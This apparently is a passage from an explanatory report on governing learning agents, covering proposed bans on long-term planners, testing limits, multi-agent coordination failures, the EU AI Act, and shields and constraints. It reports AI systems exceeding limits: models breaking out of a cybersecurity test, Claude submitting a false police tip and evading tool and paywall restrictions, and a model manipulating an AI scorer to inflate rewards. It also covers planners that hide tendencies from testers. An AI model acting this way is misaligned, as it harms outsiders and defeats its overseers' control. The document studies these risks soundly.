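A law would also have to define a long period. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.6% of its original value, while with 0.999 it counts for about 90%. There is no obvious point between these two discount factors at which planning becomes long-term. Capability is no easier to measure. Cohen suggests listing dangerous capabilities and estimating the resources needed to produce them, such as the computation used in training.

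Osogami agrees that these agents should never be developed, but rejects training computation as the measure. Agents increasingly get their reasoning ability from computation done while they are in use, which a limit on training would miss. Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. In the simplest version, regulators would allow sequences of T actions only once they knew that all shorter sequences were very low risk.

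Limiting the number of steps an agent may take has the advantage that its actions are easier to observe than the state of the world. But ten agents limited to 100 steps each could pass a task along for 1,000 steps, so regulators would have to count steps across the whole group. Experience with shorter sequences is also weak evidence of how an agent will behave over longer ones if it is waiting for a better opportunity.

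Others doubt that agents are so easy to separate from safer systems. Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people, but concedes that someone might retrain them to pursue another goal. In *Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn that leading AI systems are rapidly developing the ability to plan over long periods, and look for a safer path in systems that are not agents. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post of the same name objects that a program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone uses its ratings to choose moves. The difference lies in how people use the program, which a rule about what developers may build would not control.

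According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models had broken out of an isolated cybersecurity test and compromised another company's systems. The incident confirms that a test can do real damage, but the test also exposed a tendency that the models could have hidden until release. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that tests can prove that a system has a capability, but that evaluating the risk that it will act against its developers' intentions may be intractable. Bad behaviour in a test is therefore much more informative than good behaviour from a system that may recognise the test.

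Cohen accepts that the ban would also stop some harmless agents. He reports that many academics dismiss the danger as speculation, or say that other risks worry them more, without disputing either step of the reasoning, though this is an opponent's account of their views. A more substantial objection is that the ban could be very hard to lift. If nobody may build capable long-term planners, researchers will have to use theory and weaker systems to learn how to make them safe, and Cohen himself argues that success with weaker systems may not carry over. The ban would still be justified if such agents would probably seek control and could get it, but someone who rejects either assumption has much less reason to treat them differently from other dangerous systems.

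## What can be checked before release and what only use reveals

Trials can reveal a good deal about delivery robots and speed-limit controllers because these systems, unlike the long-term planners Cohen would ban, have no incentive to deceive their testers. But trials are bad at reproducing the behavior of other companies' agents and of people, who will change their habits once the systems are deployed.

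### Four kinds of check

Testers first need a written specification that defines failure. For the invented pavement example, it might read: "When the pavement is too narrow for both, the robot stops until the pedestrian has passed, in at least 99 of every 100 encounters." The wording matters a great deal. The Tartu study, for example, counted driving past behind a pedestrian as yielding. The specification should also name where the system may operate, so that someone notices if the operator moves it to an untested street.

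Simulation lets developers run millions of encounters, including dangerous ones, without hurting anybody. But developers have to supply the other road users. Copies of the same policy are too accommodating, and recorded people cannot react to what the policy does. It helps to add older versions of the policy, agents trained on different rewards, and crude programs that never yield, but the simulation will still include only the kinds of road users the developers thought of.

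A language model can score the runs cheaply, but an experiment described by Hammond and colleagues should make developers wary of using one. The experimenters trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, on 120 texts mentioning that certain phrases can manipulate language models. They then asked it to write film reviews for a score between 0 and 10. It used such a phrase to obtain a score of 1,000 about 4% of the time when told that another language model would do the scoring, but never did so when told that people would. Reinforcement learning with rewards from a scorer vulnerable to the trick quickly made the attempts more common. The experimenters had planted the trick in the training texts, but models trained on internet text can learn about it there too.

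Tests with human partners show how people react to the machine, but volunteers on a test pavement know that the robot is on trial, and they go home before they form habits around it. These tests are good at finding common failures, but they involve too few people to rule out rare ones reliably. If 300 typical, independent encounters pass without a serious breach, testers can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. At a rate of 1%, a fleet of 1,000 robots that each met 200 people a day would commit 2,000 serious breaches daily. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 encounters without a serious breach.

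In a staged field trial, the operator starts on a few streets and expands only after meeting set conditions. The trial includes ordinary pedestrians, even those who would never volunteer. It also affects people who neither built the robots nor agreed to test them, so it is already a small deployment.

### Two drivers and an ambulance

Agents that pass every test individually can still fail when they interact. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this with two copies of the language model GPT-3.5. They trained one on American driving rules, under which drivers pull right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull left. A third model described scenes in which an ambulance approached from behind on a two-lane road, and the two driving models each chose a move, such as changing lanes or keeping their speed. Their moves blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations,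 compared with 2 of 40 for two copies without this training.

This is a problem of zero-shot coordination, in which agents that have never met must act compatibly on their first attempt. Each driver was following a good convention, so testing it on its own country's rules would probably have revealed no problem.

The difference between 31 and 2 is too large to be luck, but the experiment was very different from real driving. The drivers were language models that had not learned by reinforcement, and they chose from a short list of moves. A regulator could also prevent this failure by requiring every car to follow the local rule. The worry is more serious where no such rule exists. For example, a delivery robot that has learned to reverse out of a blocked passage will work well with another company's robot that has learned to wait, but if both have learned to wait, they will get stuck and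 hold up anyone behind them.

The number of joint tests grows quickly as more companies deploy agents. Ten companies' agents form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and whenever one company updates its policy, its nine pairs need testing again. Companies may also be reluctant to share their agents with competitors. Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments could help coordinate the tests, for instance through AI safety institutes. A neutral body could run each company's policy without showing it to the others, though it would have to keep up with the updates.

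An easier precaution is to limit the damage from combinations of agents that nobody tested. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which automatically pause trading when prices move too sharply, whichever programs are responsible. Robots could stop and call a human operator after 30 seconds of deadlock. Engineers can install such a rule before release without knowing which encounter will trigger it.

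### A hundred cars near Nashville

The trial of learned controllers in 100 cars took place in November 2022 on Interstate 24, the road that later received learned speed limits. Jang, Lee and Bayen (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, call it the largest field test of traffic-smoothing automated vehicles up to 2023. The trial targeted stop-and-go waves, in which one driver brakes slightly, the next brakes harder, and traffic further back stops for no visible reason. A car that leaves a suitable gap and holds a steadier speed can absorb part of the wave, which saves fuel for the drivers behind it.

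*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes training a controller in a one-lane simulation that replayed recorded trips from Interstate 24. The controller observed the speed and distance of the car in front and some information about traffic further ahead. When it controlled 4% of the simulated cars, fuel use fell by more than 15% on recordings with many traffic waves.

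The cars in the road trial did not learn as a group. Jang and colleagues describe scaling up single-agent algorithms, so the trial is evidence about many learned controllers working at once, but not about joint training.

According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), more than 60 researchers took part, and the team spent several months planning how to put the cars on the road safely and what share of the traffic they should make up. Each car had a driver, and the controller handled only cruise control. The team observed the effects on a 4.2-mile stretch where, as Zhang and colleagues describe, 276 cameras on tall poles film the traffic and software turns the video into a track for each vehicle.

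*Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of the team's own account, reports energy savings of 15–20% around the controlled cars and smaller traffic waves. This is close to the simulated result, although the two figures do not measure the same thing. The team calculated energy use from the vehicles' recorded movements and did not measure fuel consumption directly. Traffic also varies from day to day, so a trial lasting days cannot show how much of the saving was due to the controlled cars. It also cannot show how other drivers would adapt. If they learned that some cars always leave a gap, they might start cutting into it, and the saving could shrink.

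The other drivers took part too, because the controlled cars altered their journeys and the cameras recorded them. It is unclear what they were told. More than 150,000 vehicles pass the cameras daily, so asking each driver was not feasible, and many commuters would have had no practical alternative route even if a notice had been well publicised. The danger to these drivers was probably small, but they could still object to being filmed for research.

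### Conditions for an experiment on the public

Van de Poel proposes sixteen conditions for judging trials like this one. They derive from the principles that govern medical experiments on people: avoid harm, do good, respect autonomy and be just. According to *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace*, he added responsibility as a fifth principle.

| Concern | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Learning without doing much harm | No other reasonable way of learning about the risks and benefits remains. The experimenters monitor the effects while protecting privacy, and they are able and willing to adapt or stop. They contain risks as far as is reasonable, expand deliberately, avoid locking people in to the technology, and do not undermine society's resilience. |
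| Benefit and responsibility | The experimenters can reasonably expect social benefits. Everyone knows who is responsible for running, monitoring, changing and stopping the experiment. |
| A say for those affected | They know about the experiment, a democratically legitimate body approves it, and they can influence it and withdraw from it. |
| Justice | Vulnerable people stay out, receive extra protection or benefit particularly. Hazards and benefits are fairly distributed. Harm is reversible or, if not, the people harmed receive compensation. |

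The Nashville trial does well on the conditions about harm because it was small and temporary, it followed extensive simulation, and the drivers could take over. It does worse on withdrawal, which is a problem for almost any experiment on a public road.

An operator can meet some of the conditions before release, such as obtaining approval and deciding who may stop the fleet. Others depend on what the operator does after release. Once the robots are profitable, keeping a promise to stop them costs the operator money, so a city would be wise to write the stopping rule into the permit. Many of the conditions also leave room for disagreement about what is reasonable.

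The conditions are hardest to apply when several companies experiment in the same place. Suppose one company doubles its fleet in the week that another updates its policy, and complaints from pedestrians triple. Each company monitors its own experiment, but neither can tell which change caused the increase, and stopping one fleet may not solve the problem. Somebody has to be responsible for the combined effects, and the city is the obvious candidate because it could require companies to stagger their changes and share their complaint records.

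### Reward reports

A specification written before release goes out of date as the system learns or the engineers revise its reward. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposes reward reports to address this problem. They add an account of what the system is optimising to the kind of information already recorded in model cards for trained models and datasheets for datasets. The paper calls for designers to write a reward report before deployment, so that regulators and others affected can discuss the choice of reward before it is settled. It lists training multiple agents among the design choices that create risk.

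*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops the idea into a living document. It covers what the system is meant to optimise and why, whom it affects, who oversees it, how engineers built and evaluated it, and how they will maintain it, and it includes a log of each later change. The paper's examples include a chatbot, a film recommender and a traffic-control project.

For the invented delivery robots, the log might begin in March with a reward that measures only delay and a note that both robots push past pedestrians. In April the operator subtracts 3 for each push that draws a complaint, but the robots keep pushing because at that penalty each still does best by copying the other. In May the operator raises the penalty to 5 and the robots yield. By July complaints are close to zero, but a street survey finds that some older residents have stopped using the pavement. Without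 the survey, the low number of complaints would have looked like success. A new engineer who had no log to read might cut the penalty back to 3 to save time, not knowing that the robots could then keep pushing if they ever started again.

The log is useful only if somebody looks for effects that the reward leaves out. The operator who writes the report may prefer not to, so a city could ask residents to contribute. Nobody could write a thoughtful entry for every version of a system that changes as often as Cursor Tab, the code-suggestion program, but software could record routine updates and leave people to explain changes in the reward and unexpected trends. Readers would still learn little from a report on one company's robots about how they behave around another's, unless the two companies exchanged their logs.

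### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its main duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. A provider is roughly the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The high-risk category includes programs that assess people's creditworthiness, as well as safety components in road traffic management, so a European counterpart of the Interstate 24 controllers might well qualify. An ordinary retailer's pricing agent is not in the category. Cars mostly fall outside these duties because the Act leaves them to the law on vehicle approval.

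| Stage | Main duty | What it requires about other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Before market entry | Manage risks, and test against measures and thresholds set in advance (Article 9) | Nothing specific, though foreseeable risks could include interactions |
| Before market entry | Prepare technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV) | Describe how the system interacts with other AI systems, where applicable |
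| Before market entry | Make the system accurate and robust (Article 15) | Make it as resilient as possible to errors arising from interaction with people or other systems |
| Trials in real conditions | Submit a plan, obtain approval and get participants' informed consent (Articles 60 and 61) | Nothing specific |
| After market entry | Monitor performance throughout the system's life (Article 72) | Analyse interaction with other AI systems, where relevant |
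| After market entry | Report serious incidents, normally within 15 days (Article 73) | Nothing specific |

None of these duties yet binds high-risk systems in practice. The duties that apply before market entry were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems, such as credit models, and a year later for systems built into regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the first deadline, according to the law firm Cooley. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those in products.

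The postponement does not cover the chapter containing the duties to monitor systems and report incidents, but it delays the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. On a natural reading, then, the monitoring and reporting duties apply to no systems until the delayed rules take effect.

The Act covers interactions between systems only in part. Each provider has to describe how its own system interacts with others, prepare for the errors those interactions cause and, where relevant, study the interactions after release. The Act does not require competitors to test their systems together, and it makes nobody responsible for what the systems do as a group, so three lenders could each comply fully while all wrongly refusing the same applicants.

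The reassessment rule leaves another gap for systems that learn. A provider must have a high-risk system assessed again after a substantial modification, unless it planned the change and documented it at the first assessment. But when a competitor updates its own agents, the first provider's system has not been modified, even if it now behaves quite differently around them. Monitoring is the only one of these duties likely to reveal this, so much depends on how "where relevant" is interpreted. Regulators could help by stating that interactions are always relevant when several learning systems act on the same people.

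### Tests that reach outsiders

The Act exempts research and testing before market entry, but not testing in real-world conditions. This distinction depends on developers knowing which kind of test they are running. Recent events at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, suggest that they sometimes do not. Although these events did not involve jointly trained agents, they show how an evaluation can affect people outside the company before anyone has decided to expose them to anything.

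Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got round restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

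Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, as though it might have information about a killing. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so no detective wasted time on it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, more than eleven weeks later.

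The design of the test contributed a lot to this. A model that must perform tasks on random live webpages will sooner or later reach a page where the task requires contacting a stranger. A specification could have ruled out submitting forms, and copies of the websites would have made mistakes harmless. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviours to persistence, its term for Claude working around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. This is harder to prevent with a list of forbidden actions, because the list may not include the next workaround.

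Detection was slow because it relied largely on reading records afterwards. In *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, Rijo (2026) reports that most of the cases were found in a review that began in July with cybersecurity tests and later widened to other runs where Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents or of runs reviewed, so outsiders cannot work out how common the behaviour was. It has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools reliably catch such actions. The tools blocked every case in the report, but Anthropic already knew about those cases.

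Cutting off internet access during tests protects outsiders but makes the tests less realistic. Anthropic had enabled access in some tests to grade Claude on real-world tasks, and a model that does well on copies of websites may do worse on real ones. A reasonable compromise would be to use copies first, then live sites whose owners have agreed, with monitoring that can block an action before it takes effect. The same precautions are needed during training, when a model may try actions on real websites while it is still learning which ones bring reward. Anthropic's review now extends to the reinforcement learning environments in which Claude has internet access.

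## Norms as limits on what agents may do

Anthropic responded to the false tip partly with tools that can block an action before it takes effect. Engineers could give delivery robots a similar filter, or they could write a limit into the learning problem. Both approaches treat a norm as a constraint, whereas if it were only another term in the reward, enough saved time could outweigh it. Some constraints cap how often an agent breaks a norm on average, while stricter ones apply to every action.

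### A limit on the average

A constrained Markov game is a Markov game with costs and limits added. In the version defined by Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, the agents share one reward, and each agent i also has a cost and a limit cᵢ. The agents look for the policies that maximise

E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

while keeping, for every agent i,

E[Cᵢ₀ + γCᵢ₁ + γ²Cᵢ₂ + …] ≤ cᵢ.

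E is the expected value, Rₜ is the shared reward at step t, Cᵢₜ is agent i's cost at that step, and γ is the discount factor. For the pavement robots, the cost could be 1 for each push and 0 otherwise.

If the operator limits each robot to an average of 0.1 pushes per encounter, without discounting, each robot can push 100 times in 1,000 encounters. A robot whose partner always yields gains 2 from every push, so its best policy within the limit uses all 100. It will also use them where they save the most time, which may mean pushing past the slowest walkers. If both robots use their full allowance and choose independently, at least one of them pushes in 190 of the 1,000 encounters on average, although each keeps to its own limit.

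A limit on the discounted total of pushes can let a robot push constantly in later encounters. With γ = 0.99, a steady 0.1 pushes per encounter adds up to a discounted total of 10. A robot that could count its encounters could yield in the first 230 and push in every one after that, and its discounted total would still be below 10. Designers who want a steady rate should therefore limit the average per encounter.

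A limit of zero rules out pushing altogether, since costs cannot be negative. But no policy can meet this limit if every available action risks breaking the norm. Average limits suit harms that matter mainly in total, such as noise. They are much less suited to wrongs against particular people, because someone the robot pushes past has the same complaint whether or not the robot stayed within its limit.

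### Raising the penalty until the limit holds

Designers usually enforce a limit on norm breaches with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, an adjustable penalty. The agent maximises its reward minus λ × (breach rate − limit). The training algorithm raises λ when the breach rate is above the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, when the rate is below the limit. Designers therefore choose an acceptable breach rate, and the algorithm finds the penalty that produces it.

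If the other robot always yields, pushing raises the robot's net reward when λ is below 2 and lowers it when λ is above 2, so λ hovers around 2. At exactly 2, the robot does equally well whether or not it pushes, so the penalty does not keep it to one push in ten. It may alternate between always pushing and never pushing, and meet the limit only on average over training. An operator who released the latest policy might release one that always pushes.

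The method has a deeper problem when there are several agents. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates it with a small example. In the paper's games, a cost can depend on what all the agents do together, as it must for a norm like "at least one robot yields". Two agents each choose between two actions, slow and fast. They earn 3 if both go slow, 4 if both go fast and 2 if they differ. The cost is 1 when both go fast and 0 otherwise, and the limit on the average cost is ½.

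Agents acting independently do best when each goes fast about 71% of the time, which earns about 3.09 and just meets the limit. The multiplier method gives λ = 1. At that penalty, "both slow" and "both fast" each score 3.5, so the method may return either, even though "both fast" reaches twice the limit. A single controller could toss one coin for both agents and earn 3.5 within the limit, but agents tossing separate coins would often choose different actions. This is why the method has a sound theoretical basis for one agent but not for several. The pavement robots have a similar difficulty. At any penalty between 2 and 4, it is an equilibrium for both robots to yield and also for both to push.

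Alatur and colleagues propose starting from policies that already meet the limits. In each round, the agent with the most to gain changes its policy while the others keep theirs, and it may only choose a policy that keeps the group within the limits. They prove that in one class of games this process ends at an approximate equilibrium, where no agent can gain much by a permitted change. Such an equilibrium can favor one agent. If the two robots share an allowance of 0.1 pushes per encounter, one robot can use all of it while the other always yields, because any push by the second would break the limit.

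### Staying within the limits during training

Gu and colleagues' own algorithm, multi-agent constrained policy optimisation (MACPO), aims to respect the limits throughout training. The agents take turns to update, as in Xu and colleagues' fairness method, and here the order is random. Each agent considers only policies that are close to its current one and whose estimated cost, plus a margin for error, is within the limit. It picks the one with the highest estimated reward. Gu and colleagues prove that the shared reward never falls from one round to the next, and that all later policies meet the limits if the starting ones do.

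The margin makes this hard to use because it grows with the size of the policy change, multiplied by a factor that includes 4γ/(1 − γ)², which is 39,600 when γ is 0.99. Policies could therefore change only slightly in each round. The version for neural networks drops the margin, checks a sample of states instead of all of them, and approximates the reward and cost. If an update breaks a limit, the next step aims only to reduce the cost. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) points out that these practical updates do not guarantee that the limit holds on every run. The exact theorem does not guarantee this either, since it covers only the expected cost.

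Gu and colleagues tested MACPO and a multiplier method on simulated robots that had to move without hitting unsafe areas, with separate agents controlling different parts of each robot's body. Both methods soon reduced measured safety violations to about zero, even when they started from unsafe policies, while three unconstrained methods kept committing them. The multiplier method generally earned more reward than MACPO, but neither earned more than the best unconstrained method on any task. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that MACPO requires a lot of computation and that the multiplier method gives no hard guarantee. The agents in these tests also shared a reward and a body, unlike rival delivery companies.

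### Blocking actions one at a time

A shield is a filter that checks every action before it takes effect. The engineers on Interstate 24 used a simple one when they removed forbidden speed limits from the policy's options. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) shows how to build a shield for several learners.

Engineers have to supply a rule, written in temporal logic (which has operators such as "always" and "until"), and a rough model of how the environment responds to the agents' joint actions. A program then discards every state in which the agents have broken the rule. Next, it discards every state from which they could no longer be sure of avoiding a discarded one, and repeats this step until no more states drop out. The shield allows a joint action only if it leads to one of the remaining states. For example, it would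 stop a robot from speeding up towards a doorway if the robot could not brake in time for someone stepping out.

A central shield checks the joint action of all the agents. If the action is unsafe, the shield substitutes a safe one that changes as few agents' choices as possible, and penalises the agents it overrides. This guarantees safety from the first step of training, however badly the agents behave, but only against events included in the shield's model of the environment. If the model leaves out pedestrians leaping in front of a moving robot, the guarantee does not cover them, but including them may force the shield to keep the robot parked.

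ElSayed-Aly and colleagues first tried to prevent collisions with penalties alone, using a basic form of Q-learning on four small maps. Raising the penalty did not reliably prevent collisions, and on two maps the agents stopped pursuing their targets. Shields eliminated the collisions. In a test with four agents over 20,000 training episodes, an unshielded method had about 207 collisions in one layout and 14,419 in another, while the shielded version had none in either.

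A central shield becomes exponentially harder to compute as the number of agents grows, and the team could not build one for more than two agents on its maps. The four-agent test used factored shields, each covering one area. An agent can cross from one area to another only if both shields allow it. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) also describes dynamic shields, which merge when agents come near each other. With either kind, the agents in an area have to submit their actions to a common program, which rival companies may not agree to.

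### Giving each agent its own filter

Separate filters avoid the common program, but like separate rules for two sellers' prices, they cannot allow exactly the acceptable combinations. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) starts with two agents that can each wait or go, where the only unsafe combination is both going. If each filter allows only actions that are safe whatever the other agent does, neither agent may ever go.

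The solution is for the agents to make promises. If B promises always to wait, A's filter can allow A to go. This rules out one harmless combination, in which B goes and A waits, but keeps the other, in which A goes and B waits. Before training, a program checks that the promises together ensure that the agents follow the rule, and that every agent will always have an action that keeps its own promise. The agents can rely on one another's promises, whereas in the 2024 method each agent could rely only on the promises of agents earlier in a fixed order.

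In one of the six test tasks, two agents stand on plates that hold doors open while a third runs through. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Ordinary separate filters would never let it through, because the other two might step off their plates, but it can go through once they promise to stay. In three of the six tasks, no set of ordinary separate filters could enforce the chosen rule. In the largest settings, the program considered up to 12,001 sets of promises and certified up to 390. The training algorithm then tries out certified sets and increasingly uses those that bring the team the most reward. It switches sets only between episodes, so the guarantee holds throughout.

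All six tasks are cooperative, but robots on a pavement may have rival owners. Each owner would want the other's robot to promise to yield, because only the robot that yields loses time. The guarantee also fails as soon as a robot without a certified filter appears. A city could address both problems by assigning the promises itself, for example by direction of travel, and requiring every robot to keep them.

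A filter on one robot also has to work with what that robot can see. In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) build shields for agents that cannot communicate. Each shield tracks every situation consistent with what its agent has observed and looks for actions that are safe in all of them. The results below are for agents moving at random on a grid of 16 cells, nine of which are obstacles.

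| Agents and shield | Collision | No action known to be safe | All reach their targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, no shield | 72.7% | – | 27.3% |
| Two seeing two cells, cautious shield | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| Two seeing two cells, permissive shield | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| Two seeing nothing around them, permissive shield | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| Three seeing one cell, permissive shield | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
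| Three seeing two cells, permissive shield | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

The cautious shield often avoided collisions by keeping agents still. The permissive one was much more useful, but only when the agents could see enough. Better sensors may therefore improve a robot's compliance more than better training would. However, these results come from tiny grids, so the percentages are not forecasts for a street.

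### Checking actions against written norms

A normative supervisor is a filter between an agent's sensors and its policy, designed for norms that have exceptions and priorities. The norms are written in defeasible deontic logic, in which an exception or a stronger rule can override a conclusion. Further rules link the norms to the agent's moves. On the pavement, one such rule might be that driving forward counts as pushing when a pedestrian is within two metres. At each step, the supervisor turns the current situation into a list of facts. A theorem prover, a program that derives what follows from given statements, then uses these facts and the norms to work out which actions are forbidden. The policy chooses the best remaining action.

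Engineers compute most shields in advance, but the supervisor reasons about the norms at every step, so an operator can change a norm without retraining the policy. The supervisor can also apply contrary-to-duty obligations, which are hard to express in the temporal logic that shields commonly use.

The supervisor's developers tested it on the arcade game *Pac-Man*, with a norm against eating ghosts. Over 1,000 games, an agent without the supervisor ate an average of 1.74 ghosts per game. With the supervisor, the agent averaged 0.043 and still won about 91% of its games. Checking the norms took about a millisecond on average. Almost all the remaining breaches happened when ghosts hemmed Pac-Man in, so that any move might lead to eating one.

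Because the supervisor checks only one move ahead, it cannot keep the agent out of such traps unless someone writes a norm against approaching them. When the developers also forbade Pac-Man to eat the pellets that make ghosts edible, it ate no ghosts but won only 14% of its games, partly because the policy had learned without the norm. The policy still ranked the blocked move first, and its second-ranked move was sometimes to stand still until a ghost arrived. By contrast, Yang and Yoshida found that adding their permissive shield to a finished policy worked about as well as training with it, though they tested this only on a nine-cell grid. Training with the filter in place seems safer when the norm blocks an action the agent would otherwise take often.

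The ghosts in these tests moved at random, so the results are not evidence about how supervised agents would adapt to one another.

### Improving a policy within an obligation

*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) makes obligations part of the search for a policy. One example is a home-care robot rewarded for finishing its tasks quickly, in a household where breakfast usually follows the shower. In this method, an obligation typically sets a minimum probability, as in "with probability at least 0.85, reach the goal without first entering a hazard".

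The algorithm starts with a policy that meets the obligation. It goes through the states in turn and considers only actions that keep the probability of success from that state at or above the threshold. It switches to the permitted action with the highest expected total reward if that improves on the current action, and it stops when no switch helps. Makarova and Abbas offer a proof that the final policy meets the obligation and that no permitted change in a single state would improve it. A better policy may still exist, but reaching it could require several changes at once. In tests on two models with four and six states, the algorithm sometimes stopped at an inferior policy. Random exploration helped, but on the hardest task the best setting found the best policy in only 42 of 100 runs.

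The proof that the obligation survives each switch also seems to have a gap. Suppose a robot has a 60% chance of reaching a quiet street and otherwise fails. From the quiet street, its current route succeeds 90% of the time, so its overall chance is 54%, which is above a threshold of 50%. A faster route from there succeeds 50% of the time. Switching to it passes the check at the quiet street but lowers the overall chance to 30%. Rechecking the probability from the start of the journey before accepting each switch would fix this.

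The method treats other agents as part of the environment's randomness, so a policy that meets the obligation now may stop meeting it if those agents keep learning.

### How the guarantees compare

| Method | What it limits | When the limit holds | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrange multiplier | Expected cost | At best, after training | With several agents, the result may break the limit |
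| MACPO, exact version | Expected cost | After every update | Exact calculations, very small updates and a start within the limits |
| MACPO with neural networks | Expected cost | By the end of training in most tests | No firm guarantee |
| Shield | Every action | From the first step of training | A correct model, and a shield on every agent the rule covers |
| Normative supervisor | Every action, unless all of them break a norm | Whenever it is running | Correct facts and adequate norms |
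| Improvement within an obligation | Probability of failure | After every switch, with the extra check | Known probabilities that do not change |

A guarantee that holds during training matters most when agents learn among people. Collisions in a simulator hurt nobody, so for agents trained there, only their behaviour after release matters. To keep that behaviour safe, the operator has to keep the shield or supervisor running, because a policy trained with one may never have learned to avoid the actions it blocked.

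For serious harms, checking every action is clearly better than limiting the average harm, provided that engineers can model the situation well enough. Where they cannot, an average limit is still worth having, but the operator should be open that it allows some harm.

### When nothing is permitted

Sometimes every available action breaks a norm. For example, a robot blocking a doorway may have a pedestrian in front of it, a wheelchair user behind it and an ambulance crew trying to get through.

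The methods respond to such situations differently. If no policy can meet an average limit, the multiplier keeps rising until the reward hardly counts, and the agent reduces its cost as far as it can. The program that builds a central shield may detect that no safe starting state remains, which at least warns the engineers before release. The normative supervisor scores each action by how many norms it would follow and how many it would break, then allows the actions with the best score. This count can treat blocking a doorway and knocking someone over as one breach each, so designers would need to weight the norms by seriousness.

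Makarova and Abbas's algorithm allows every action once the obligation has become impossible to meet. A robot whose only obligation was never to push would therefore be free to do anything after its first push. Contrary-to-duty obligations prevent this by specifying what an agent must do if it breaks another obligation. In one *Pac-Man* test, the developers added the rule that if Pac-Man did eat a ghost, it had to do so standing still. In a trap where every move broke the main norm, the supervisor then recommended only standing still. Similarly, a delivery robot could be required to stop after a push, let the person pass and alert its operator.

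Many filters keep the agent where it is as a fallback. This is usually sensible for a slow robot, but not on a tram line. It can also cause deadlock when two robots meet, so developers should test the fallbacks together as well as individually.

Making an exception for situations where a breach is unavoidable can also encourage a learner to enter them. In another *Pac-Man* test, the agent could eat ghosts freely after its first breach. It committed 55 breaches in 1,000 games, compared with about 43 ghosts eaten under the plain norm. According to the developers, the reward for the later ghosts drew the agent into situations where it could not avoid the first breach. The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance, but the exception does create this incentive, and designers could remove it by withholding any reward an agent gains through a breach.

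## Norms as a weighted part of the reward

A filter protects people only while it is running. Designers can instead put a penalty for breaking a norm into the reward, so that trained agents have nothing to gain by breaking it. Ethical embedding is a method for working out how large the penalty must be when several agents learn at once.

### Adding an ethical reward

The method grew out of a street simulation in *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020), where two agents walked to their destinations while a piece of rubbish blocked the way. An agent could shove the rubbish aside, even into the other agent, or push it to a bin. Each agent could expect a total reward of 5.45 if both shoved and 5.30 if both used the bin. If only one used the bin, it could expect 4.37 and the other 6.38. Shoving was therefore the dominant strategy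 and, as on the pavement, both agents did slightly better when both shoved than when both used the bin.

The team then added a penalty of 10 for throwing rubbish at the other agent and a reward of 10 for putting it in a bin. Injuries fell from 63% of episodes to none, and the rubbish ended up in a bin in every episode, up from 13%. Trips took about a tenth longer. With the penalty alone, injuries also stopped, but the rubbish reached a bin in only 45% of episodes, because the agents had no incentive to do more than avoid hurting each other.

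In 2023 the same three researchers turned this into a general method. Each agent i learns from the reward

Rᵢ = Oᵢ + w × (Nᵢ + Eᵢ).

Oᵢ is the agent's own reward, such as the time it saves. Nᵢ is zero or negative and punishes violations of moral requirements. Eᵢ is zero or positive and rewards praiseworthy acts, which are good but not required. The weight w is positive and the same for every agent. Agents that do the same thing must receive the same ethical reward, and no act can earn both praise and punishment. Which acts belong in each category depends on the ethical theory, which the method leaves others to choose.

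The researchers define the behaviour they want in three steps:

- A policy is *ethical* if, given what the other agents do, no other policy would incur smaller penalties or earn more praise.
- It is *best-ethical* if it also earns the agent the most of its own reward that any ethical policy could.
- A *best-ethical equilibrium* is a set of policies in which every agent's policy is best-ethical given the others'.

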